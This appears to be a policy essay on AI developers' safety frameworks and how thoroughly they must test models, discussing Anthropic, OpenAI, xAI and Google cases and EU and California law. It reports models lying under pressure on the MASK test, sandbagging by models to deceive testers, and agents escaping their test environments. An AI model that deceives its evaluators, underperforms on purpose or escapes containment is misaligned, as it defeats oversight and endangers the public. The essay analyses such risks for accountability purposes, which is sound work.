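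Anthropic also blamed the three-month schedule, saying it had led teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. It extended the interval between assessments to six months.

### A required argument with no fixed tests

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. For each capability threshold, it now recommends that developers "make a strong argument" that their models will not lead to the relevant harm. For the less novel kinds of chemical and biological weapons, developers should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the model. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

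These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. If it has clear evidence that it leads with a "highly capable" model and that no competitor will soon have one, it will require such an argument of itself and delay development and deployment as needed. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to match them, again with delays if necessary. Otherwise, its main commitment on evidence is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering evaluations, safeguards and its reasoning about the risk. It also promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and that phrase is all that remains of the 1% rule.

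Anthropic (2026) explained the change mainly by its experience as its models approached the old thresholds. It had expected preset capability levels to be reasonably clear, but found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. It had applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution. It also gave political and competitive reasons, namely that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone.

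The evidence about biology supports the decision to stop relying on quick tests, but it doesn't obviously support dropping a standard for elicitation. If a model passes every easy test, more elicitation on those tests won't help, but the developer still has to decide how much effort to put into the hard ones. The competitive reasons don't apply to testing, because a company that would fall behind by pausing alone can still find out what its model can do.

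For one threshold, Anthropic's policy now relies less on testing. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress. The second condition requires the rate of progress to double. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year (threefold from computing power and threefold from efficiency), doubling the rate would mean two years' growth in one, or about 81-fold. No benchmark can measure this acceleration, and better prompting can't elicit it. Anthropic has to infer it from the pace of its own work, then judge whether AI was the cause.

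The definition has needed repeated revision. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that "double" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. Version 3.4, in July, excluded a case in which AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Between the two, Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Evaluation protocols can go out of date, and these revisions suggest that the thresholds themselves also change often.

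Gallagher thinks version 3 shows the strongest developer commitment giving way to commercial pressure. Her best evidence is from Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He wrote that the old framework had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Such pressure directly discourages thorough elicitation, since the easiest way to find that a model lacks a capability is to stop looking early. Karnofsky's point can therefore be used to defend version 3, because removing the automatic pause removes a reason to under-elicit, or to support Gallagher's conclusion that companies shouldn't be judging themselves.

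Requiring a "strong argument" also raises a practical problem, because somebody has to decide whether the argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and would like third parties to judge. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on each Risk Report, and in certain cases the board and an oversight trust also approve it. The policy requires outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the trust asks for it. A third party will also check once a year that Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The annual review therefore doesn't assess whether an argument is strong, even though the policy rejects fixed tests on the grounds that a procedure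 can't settle the question of risk.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI described this classification as a precaution in the model's system card. The Midas Project argued that under the Preparedness Framework, the classification required safeguards against misalignment, which protect against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI had not fully put those safeguards in place. Gallagher notes that OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

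OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal independently over a long period. It held, based on proxy evaluations, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but also said that it had no robust way to evaluate it. Gallagher cites outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

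This dispute is mainly about what triggers the safeguards. If the Midas Project reads the clause correctly, High cyber capability is enough to trigger them. OpenAI had already accepted that classification, so it would have owed the safeguards under either reading of the duty to test, and further testing could not have changed that.

The thoroughness of the testing matters only if OpenAI reads the clause correctly, because its defence then depends on the finding about autonomy. A supporter of the protocol-only reading could say that the framework lets OpenAI choose the tests, and that OpenAI chose and ran some proxies and the model did not qualify. On the fair-assessment reading, this isn't enough. A proxy is reassuring only if it is easier than the real thing, and a company with no robust way to measure an ability is poorly placed to know whether its proxy is easier.

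OpenAI was also more cautious about the cybersecurity half of its condition than the autonomy half. It assumed the model had High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that out. It had no robust evaluation of autonomy, but concluded from proxies that the model fell short. The proxies may have been strong enough to justify the difference. If they weren't, the precautionary approach would have required OpenAI to assume autonomy as well, and to apply the safeguards on either interpretation of the clause.

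The charge of bad drafting is harder for OpenAI to rebut. A company that writes its own rules, finds an ambiguity in them just as it wants to release a model, and resolves it in favour of release will look self-serving even if it is sincere. The dispute also matters legally, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

### xAI and Grok Code Fast 1

Six days after xAI published its limit of 1 in 2 for the dishonesty rate on MASK, its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9%. The company released the model anyway, through partners and its own enterprise service.

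Gallagher treats this as a plain violation. She reports that xAI's justification was that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. xAI's claim in the card was weaker. The company wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, and that the MASK results therefore posed no "serious concerns". It did not mention the threshold or write that coding models were exempt. Elsewhere in the card, xAI wrote that it had run most of the Grok 4 evaluations on this model because people could use it for general chat.

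A higher percentage is worse here, unlike on many benchmarks. Gallagher gets this right for Grok Code Fast 1 but wrong for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, which she describes as having "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". The figure in xAI's card is a dishonesty rate, so the model passed by one point. An honesty rate of 49% would have meant a dishonesty rate of 51%, and xAI would have broken its limit a second time.

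These are the MASK results from xAI's cards, together with those for Grok 4 Fast in Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page:

| Model and mode | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, thinking | 49% | MASK |
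| Grok 4.1, non-thinking | 46% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.20, multiple agents | No score | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.9% | MASK-Rectified |

On the protocol-only reading, xAI broke its commitment when it deployed Grok Code Fast 1. It had run the test it named and got a result above the cutoff, and the clause covers "system deployment" with no exception for coding models. Nobody accused xAI of testing too little, so the dispute is entirely about which models the limit covers.

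xAI's defence needs the fair-assessment reading, in the version that treats a named test as one piece of evidence. It could then argue that MASK overstates the danger of a model that spends its time editing code. The framework even offers some support. In its last section, xAI wrote that for a particular "type of release", the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. But the example there is a release to trusted parties that would help defenders more than attackers, and the card makes no such case for Grok Code Fast 1. A developer who wants to set aside a bad score has to show why it misleads, and a sentence about expected use hardly does that. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control may well be greater for a model that acts on its own than for one that chats.

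xAI ran MASK without the coding harness in which most customers would use the model, so the 71.9% may be a poor estimate of how honest the model is in practice. xAI didn't make this argument, which would have justified repeating the test in the harness but not ignoring the result.

The other rows show that a benchmark clause leaves a lot open even when it includes a number. Grok 4 Fast was under the limit with reasoning and well over it without. The clause doesn't specify the mode, so the same model could pass or fail depending on that setting. Grok 4.1's 49% has a margin of error of about 3 points if one treats the 1,000 questions as a sample, so the plausible range is roughly 46% to 52%. The recorded 49% is enough to meet the commitment on the protocol-only reading, but on the fair-assessment reading it is weak evidence that the model is under the limit, because another thousand questions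 could easily have put it over.

The test itself later changed. For Grok 4.20, xAI used a modified version of MASK without describing the changes in the card. It gave no score for the multi-agent mode because the test's system prompts interfered with each agent's instructions. That reason is understandable, but xAI was deploying an unscored mode while the limit was still in force. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI used MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The correction is sensible because obvious role-play isn't deception, but nobody can tell how much of the fall from 49% to 1.9% is due to more honest models and how much to more lenient scoring. If the clause had survived, "on MASK" could have referred to more than one test.

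### Google and Deep Think

On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. According to Gallagher, it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. She argues that this was clearly the "material increase in performance" that obliges Google to run new evaluations. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

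A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which would mean that Google had pointed to tests of the wrong model. The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. Her comparison may also overstate the size of the update, because the natural baseline is the previous version of Deep Think, and she doesn't give its score.

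Suppose first that Google's reply was accurate and the underlying model had not changed. The 53-point difference would then come from how Google ran the model, much as GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on its harness. Whether the old evaluations still applied would depend on how thorough they had been. If Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro for dangerous capabilities with a comparable amount of reasoning, the results might well carry over. If it had used the ordinary mode, the results came from a system that performed far worse on hard problems, and Deep Think would be the kind of stronger elicitation that such tests should anticipate.

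If Gallagher is right about the newer model, the only question is which model the tests covered. Testing Gemini 3 Pro, however thorough the elicitation, could not fulfill a duty to test its successor. Both readings would require a fresh evaluation, even the protocol-only one, because running the named tests on the earlier model doesn't count as running the protocol.

Google's rule, as Gallagher quotes it, applies when performance increases, whether or not danger does. It therefore seems reasonable to apply it to a jump this large, even though a higher score on visual puzzles is not in itself evidence that a model can help to build a weapon or break into a network. The company's second reply may fully answer this concern. The Midas Project asked about published evaluations, while the quoted rule requires Google only to carry them out. If the additional evaluations tested the updated mode for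 the dangerous capabilities in the framework, with suitably matched elicitation, Google kept its promise on either reading, although nobody outside the company could confirm that from the spokesperson's reply.

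## What laws and government agreements require

A developer that writes its own safety framework usually also judges whether it has complied. A law can have a regulator or a court judge compliance instead, and it can set a standard for the testing. The EU has done both. California lets developers set the standard but makes them legally answerable for what they write. Agreements between governments and companies are looser, and the parties have kept some of the most relevant terms private.

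### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly those that rival the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to include adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks".

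Of the laws covered here, this one comes closest to defining the duty by a protocol, but its wording supports two readings. A provider can cite "standardised protocols" and argue that it only has to follow them. A critic can cite the stated purpose and argue that a test too weak to reveal a risk was hardly run with a view to identifying one. The provider could reply that, grammatically, the purpose may apply only to the adversarial testing. That reply wouldn't help it much, because the next item in the same list separately requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources, and it can't satisfy that requirement just by running the protocol.

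"Standardised" and "state of the art" are also hard to satisfy together, because standards usually take years to agree on and elicitation methods change much faster. A token cap that was reasonable for hacking tasks in mid-2025 would now badly understate what the best models can do.

Article 55 also creates a "presumption of conformity" for providers that comply with a harmonised standard, which is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request. Regulators presume that these providers have met their obligations, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". The people who write a standard will therefore decide much of what a provider still has to do. If a harmonised standard prescribed suite T from the earlier example, with one attempt per task, no tools and the release version, regulators would presume that the provider that scored 38% had evaluated its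 model lawfully. If the standard didn't also cover risk assessment, the provider would still have to defend its conclusion that the model was safe.

Until such a standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Those that don't must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* also explains. Article 55 attaches a presumption of conformity to harmonised standards, not to the code, and the code's drafters wrote that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the code's legal effect when it describes the code as offering a presumption of conformity.

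### The Code of Practice

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set a much more detailed standard for elicitation than the Act does. Signing is voluntary. Signatories choose their own tests, but the tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour, so no fixed suite is enough by itself. An appendix on elicitation then requires them to:

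- minimise the risk of under-elicitation, for example by adapting computing budgets, harnesses and tools, or by fine-tuning the model
- minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging
- at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario
- at least match the model's expected use, with an equivalent harness or tools, including those already used with similar models.

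The definitions make this stricter. "Best practice" is the method that providers accept as best, while "state of the art" means the forefront of research and "goes beyond best practice". A provider therefore can't defend a weak harness by showing that its competitors use the same one. Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as work that allows accurate measurement of the full range of abilities "that can likely be attained", which is close to the fair-assessment reading.

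The 38% score from the earlier example would not meet this standard. Under the Code, evaluation teams should have an engineering budget for fixing refusals and bugs that artificially lower a score, but the developer in that example fixed neither the refusals nor the truncated answers. It also tested the model without tools, although its customers and attackers would probably use them.

Even after a well-run test, the signatory must keep a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been. It must also send the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, a report explaining how it elicited the model, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such grounds include new tools,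 more computing power at the time of use, and better evaluation methods.

That last duty is relevant to the Deep Think dispute because the extra reasoning time could by itself have been grounds for an update, even if Google was right that the underlying model had not changed. When a deliberate change to a model triggers the update, the signatory has to finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market.

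The Code limits how much work a signatory must do. A signatory can use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk, and it can run lighter tests during development. Some requirements, including outside evaluation, don't apply to a model that is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed as safe. These exceptions are sensible, since testers can establish that a very weak model is unable to hack a bank without using 50 million tokens per task.

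A more serious weakness is that signatories write the risk scenarios themselves. The elicitation has to match the misusers in those scenarios, so a provider who describes an unskilled attacker with a few hours can test less than one who describes a skilled group with several months. The scenarios must be "appropriate", and the AI Office can question them, but the Code specifies no number of tokens, attempts or staff hours. Its drafters also wrote that every commitment should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which makes it hard to defend a scenario chosen to keep the testing light.

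Published practice can be compared with the appendix, at least roughly. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) did this for eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It recorded practices such as flexible token limits in hacking evaluations and results over five attempts in some weapons evaluations. Such a comparison can show that a technique is missing, but a developer can report fine-tuning and still have done it badly.

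### Access for outside evaluators

Signatories must also have qualified, independent evaluators test the model, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or the signatories searched early and found nobody suitable. They must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Where "appropriate", access can include the model's reasoning, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards.

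Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues object in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that the Code doesn't explain what "appropriate" access means in practice. The glossary does define the word, as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. But the definition depends on the purpose of the access, so an evaluator can't look up whether they should be allowed to fine-tune a model.

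To fill the gap, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

1. Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read outputs, with minimal information about the model. It can include a helpful-only version. The researchers associate it with current best practice and suggest it for minor updates or low-risk models.
2. Grey-box access adds some view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and substantial information. They associate it with the state of the art and suggest it for significant jumps in capability.
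3. White-box access adds full access to the internals, including fine-tuning, and comprehensive information. They suggest it for step changes in capability, or where the decision to deploy depends on the results.

The lowest level, black-box access, seems to conflict with the appendix on elicitation. Outside evaluators must meet the same standard as the developer's own team, which is at least the state of the art, and the appendix lists fine-tuning among its examples. An evaluator with black-box access can't fine-tune the model. That access may be enough for a minor update, but the evaluator probably couldn't do all the required work on a new flagship model. The developer could partly make up for this by doing the fine-tuning itself and sharing the results, though the evaluation would then be less independent.

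Developers have reasons to restrict access. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator could leak trade secrets or methods for bypassing safeguards, and that supervising outsiders takes staff time. They think controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts can probably manage these risks.

The Code is more concrete about time. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, though not as a strict minimum. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators UK AISI and Apollo each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week leaves little time to debug a harness, look for untried prompting methods and rerun long tasks. The EU may become more specific. Its commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, has mentioned guidance to companies on how to evaluate their models and how long that takes,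 according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

### Enforcement in the EU

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. One set covered safety, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If a provider's information isn't sufficient, the office can run its own evaluation of the model.

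For elicitation, that last power could matter more than any definition in the Code. A regulator that runs a stronger test can measure the elicitation gap directly instead of arguing about what "state of the art" means. But it would need skilled staff and good access. In spring 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described EU regulators as dependent on companies volunteering access. UK AISI was the only public body in Europe that had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos directly.

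The Commission's most pointed questions so far concern containment. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on November 6 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. *EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, says the Commission plans formal investigations of both companies, though these might not begin until January. The Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was reviewing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

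Whether the Act applies to models still in testing is disputed. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. This matters for elicitation because removing a model's refusals and giving it powerful tools improves the measurement but makes the experiment more dangerous. The Code therefore asks signatories to match their security measures to the greater access evaluators receive.

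### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, relies on each large developer's own framework for managing catastrophic risk and doesn't name a test or set a standard for elicitation. The developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" this framework (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws). A large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

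The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including how it sets and assesses capability thresholds and how it uses outside assessors. The act doesn't require the approach to be good. The legislature did write that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it put this in the introductory findings, not among the duties.

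The words "comply with" turn a voluntary protocol into a legal measure. Suppose a developer promises, in the framework it publishes under the act, to deploy a model only if it scores below 50% on suite T. Deploying a model that scored 54% would then be a violation. An analysis by the California Legislature lists failure to comply with one's own framework among the grounds for a civil penalty. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can bring the case, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

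xAI's limit on dishonesty went through this change. It was in the framework that xAI wrote for SB 53 and stayed in force until June 30, 2026, so for the first half of that year it was arguably a legal obligation. (xAI could have answered that a score for lying under pressure isn't a measure of catastrophic risk.) xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 before the act applied, but a similar release in March 2026 could have led to a penalty, and a court might have had to decide whether a modified version of MASK still counted as MASK.

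The developer's own wording determines which of the two readings the act enforces. If the framework specifies one attempt per task and no tools, a developer who tests that way has complied, and the act doesn't require further testing. If the framework promises to approximate what an adversary could get out of the model, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, then weak testing is itself a breach. If the wording is ambiguous, as in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, its meaning becomes a question of law.

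This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because an Attorney General could prove a breach of Anthropic's old 1% rule far more easily than a failure to make a "significant effort". The act partly protects against this by requiring a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. The developer must also explain how it approaches incorporating international standards and industry best practices. If a developer copied the EU Code's wording on elicitation into its framework, that wording would become enforceable in California.

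### Statements about compliance

SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks either. These rules don't apply to statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". According to a California State Assembly analysis, late changes narrowed the bill by adding this exception and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

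The exception covers statements, not conduct. A developer that misreads its framework and skips a promised test has still failed to comply, even if the mistake was sincere. If it then reports that it complied, the exception may excuse the report, provided the misreading was reasonable.

The rule on statements restores some of the duty that a narrow framework leaves out. If the framework allows the weak version of suite T, the developer can truthfully publish that the model scored 38% on the release version, with one attempt and no tools. If it instead announces that the model lacks the dangerous ability, it makes a claim about risk that the test doesn't support. A developer that knew about the refusals and truncated answers would struggle to call that claim reasonable. It could avoid the problem by testing more, but the act doesn't require that, so it could also just claim less.

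Anthropic and OpenAI have both written compliance documents separate from their main safety policies, and the act gives companies clear reasons to do so. If only the compliance document is the legal framework, a company can set ambitious targets in its voluntary policy without risking a penalty each time it misses one. It can also revise that policy without triggering the legal procedure for changes, which helps when thresholds need rewording every few months. The public has to check which document contains a given promise, because a strict elicitation standard in the voluntary policy may have no direct legal force.

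A company's voluntary safety policy may not be completely separate from its framework under SB 53. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and a critic could argue that a published voluntary policy fits this definition too. The law's rule on misleading statements also applies to any public statement a company makes about how it manages catastrophic risk, so falsely claiming to have followed the voluntary policy could break the law.

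California has begun to act against OpenAI, but the reported allegations don't concern the strength of the company's elicitation. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Department of Justice announced a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly. The state sued on November 16, 2026, alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The article also describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. If claims like these succeed, general law could apply to how a developer tests even where the developer's own framework doesn't address it.

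New York's legislature passed a more specific rule on testing in June 2025. That version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to describe how they test whether someone could misuse a model, modify it or run it with more computing power. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's approach.

### Agreements without legal force

The sixteen companies that had promised frameworks by 2024 did so in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul that May. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to assess whether their models had crossed them. Charnock and colleagues note that the commitments include external evaluations, but the companies only had to take the results into account where appropriate. The text names no test or standard of elicitation, so each company decides how to assess its models. The wording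 slightly favours the fair-assessment reading, because the companies agreed to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, not whether a particular score fell below a cutoff.

Testing by government institutes could supply the missing standard, but the terms of much of this testing are private. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release. It published a summary but not the agreements, so outsiders can't check which model versions, tools or budgets the testers were promised, or what a company must do if the testers find something alarming.

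The newer federal scheme has the same problem. President Trump signed the executive order behind it on June 2, 2026, and AGORA reproduces it as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. The order asks for about a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is roughly the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests, and much longer than UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The framework for the reviews was still confidential in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Government testers may be eliciting these models' capabilities very thoroughly, but a reader who learns that a model "passed" cannot tell whether they did.

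Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord is public but contains little about testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promise "robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They also promise an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The accord specifies no single testing method and creates no common government-appointed auditor (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

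The outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". If a company intends to run suite T with a short prompt and one attempt, an auditor could confirm that it did so every time without asking whether the score was a good measure of the model's capabilities. A more demanding auditor could argue that controls meant to monitor capabilities aren't working if they miss those capabilities. The signatories also agreed to meet and establish standards and best practices, so the accord could still produce a common elicitation standard.

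| Instrument | Named test | Elicitation standard | Duty left once the tests are run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | None; "standardised protocols", with harmonised standards to follow | State of the art | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | None; the signatory chooses | At least state of the art, matching likely misusers and expected use | Safety margin, report to the AI Office, updates when circumstances change |
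| California SB 53 | Whatever the developer's framework names | Whatever the framework promises | Follow the rest of the framework; make no misleading statements |
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | None; the company chooses | None | Judge whether the model has crossed a threshold |
| US institute agreements of 2024 | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| US pre-release reviews of 2026 (voluntary) | Not public | Not public | Not public |
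| White House accord (voluntary) | None; the company chooses | None so far | Outside audit of controls, board oversight, fixing of problems found |

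## The case that the named protocol is the whole duty

On the protocol-only reading, the developer in the earlier example kept its promise. Its model scored 38% on suite T, and the developer had no further testing to do, even though better elicitation would have produced 54%. Nobody seems to have published a full defence of this reading for AI commitments, so the argument here is largely a reconstruction. OpenAI relied on parts of it with its proxy tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, as did Google with its existing evaluations in the Deep Think dispute, but neither claimed that running a protocol ends the duty to assess a model.

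The argument from text is about what the developer promised. The arguments from notice, comparability, the lack of a natural end to testing, authority and incentives are about which reading would work better in practice, so they matter most when the wording is unclear. A reader can reject any one of them and keep the rest.

The legal support comes from disputes about contracts and medical devices. These cases are a guide to how courts read promises, but a voluntary safety framework usually isn't a contract, so no court would have to apply them to an AI developer.

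### Text

A drafter who names a test has chosen it over others. Suppose the clause about suite T specifies "one attempt per task, without tools, on the release version". Its drafters must have known that a model can be given tools and several attempts, or they wouldn't have ruled these out. If the developer also had to test with tools and many attempts, those words would be pointless.

Delaware courts reason about contracts in much the same way. Every Delaware contract contains an implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten duty not to unreasonably frustrate what the other side bargained for. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court considered how much a court can add to a contract on this basis. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) had agreed in 2019 to buy Auris, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion if the products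 reached certain milestones. The first milestone for a robot called iPlatform required clearance through "510(k)", the route by which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA then decided that iPlatform needed De Novo review, a typically longer route for new kinds of device.

The trial court held that good faith required J&J to pursue the new route and treat approval there as equivalent, but the Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision. *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026) quotes the court's description of the implied covenant as a "narrow gap-filling tool of last resort". The sellers could not use it because the change was foreseeable. The FDA had publicly signalled a shift in policy, and the contract put the risk of such developments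 on the sellers. Under the court's test, an event is foreseeable if the parties could have anticipated it and bargained over it, even if they did not expect it.

J&J's contract named one regulatory route, much as the clause about suite T names one way of testing. Better elicitation is foreseeable too. METR warned in 2024 that much stronger abilities might emerge under different circumstances, so anyone drafting an evaluation clause today can include a sentence to cover that. A&O Shearman's *More than a leap of good faith to override express terms* (2023) describes a similar limit in a case where a car dealership could not use an implied duty of good faith to contradict the express terms for ending its agreements.

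J&J still lost most of its case. The contract also required it to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the milestones, defined by its usual practice with its own priority devices. The trial court found that J&J had treated iPlatform much worse than Velys, its robot for orthopaedic surgery. J&J had made iPlatform compete with another of its robots, then merged the two projects and dropped staff bonuses for some of the milestones. The Supreme Court upheld the finding of breach for the later iPlatform milestones, even though reaching them meant going through De Novo review first. Holmes and colleagues expect the vast majority of the damages, originally more than $1 billion, to stand.

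A developer can therefore rely on the named test only if it made no other promise about effort, and many developers did make one. OpenAI promised the strongest settings and the best scaffolds available. J&J's case suggests that a good way to check such a promise is to look at how hard the developer works on the same model when it wants a high score. If its engineers spend three weeks tuning a harness for a launch benchmark and an afternoon on the hacking tests, the hacking tests did not get their best effort. Defenders of the protocol-only reading can accept all this. They argue from the text, so they give full weight to express promises of effort and object only to adding one where the developer made none.

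The Delaware court also left room for an implied duty when a contract gives one party discretion over a central matter. If that party uses its discretion to defeat the overarching purpose of the bargain, a court may require it to act reasonably and in good faith. The original clause about suite T left the version, the tools and the number of attempts to the developer, which is discretion of this kind. The argument from text is therefore good for the fully specified clause and much weaker for the open one. (Purpose and good faith are also the main grounds for demanding more testing, which the next section covers.)

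A harder problem for the defender is that the public did not negotiate anyone's safety framework, whereas the sellers of Auris negotiated their contract and could have asked for wider wording. Williams and Freund give an example in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's old policy contained a footnote that would have let the company lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards, but many readers took the commitment to pause as binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them. On a strict reading, the footnote counts. But a company that benefits from a generous public understanding of its promise is in a poor position to insist on the exact wording later.

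### Notice

Suppose a developer tests a model in March, using every method it knows, and the model scores 38%. In September an outside researcher publishes a harness with which the same model scores 54%. If compliance depended on what the model could actually do, the developer would have been in breach since March with no way of knowing it. OpenAI made a discovery of this kind about its own GPT-5.6 Sol.

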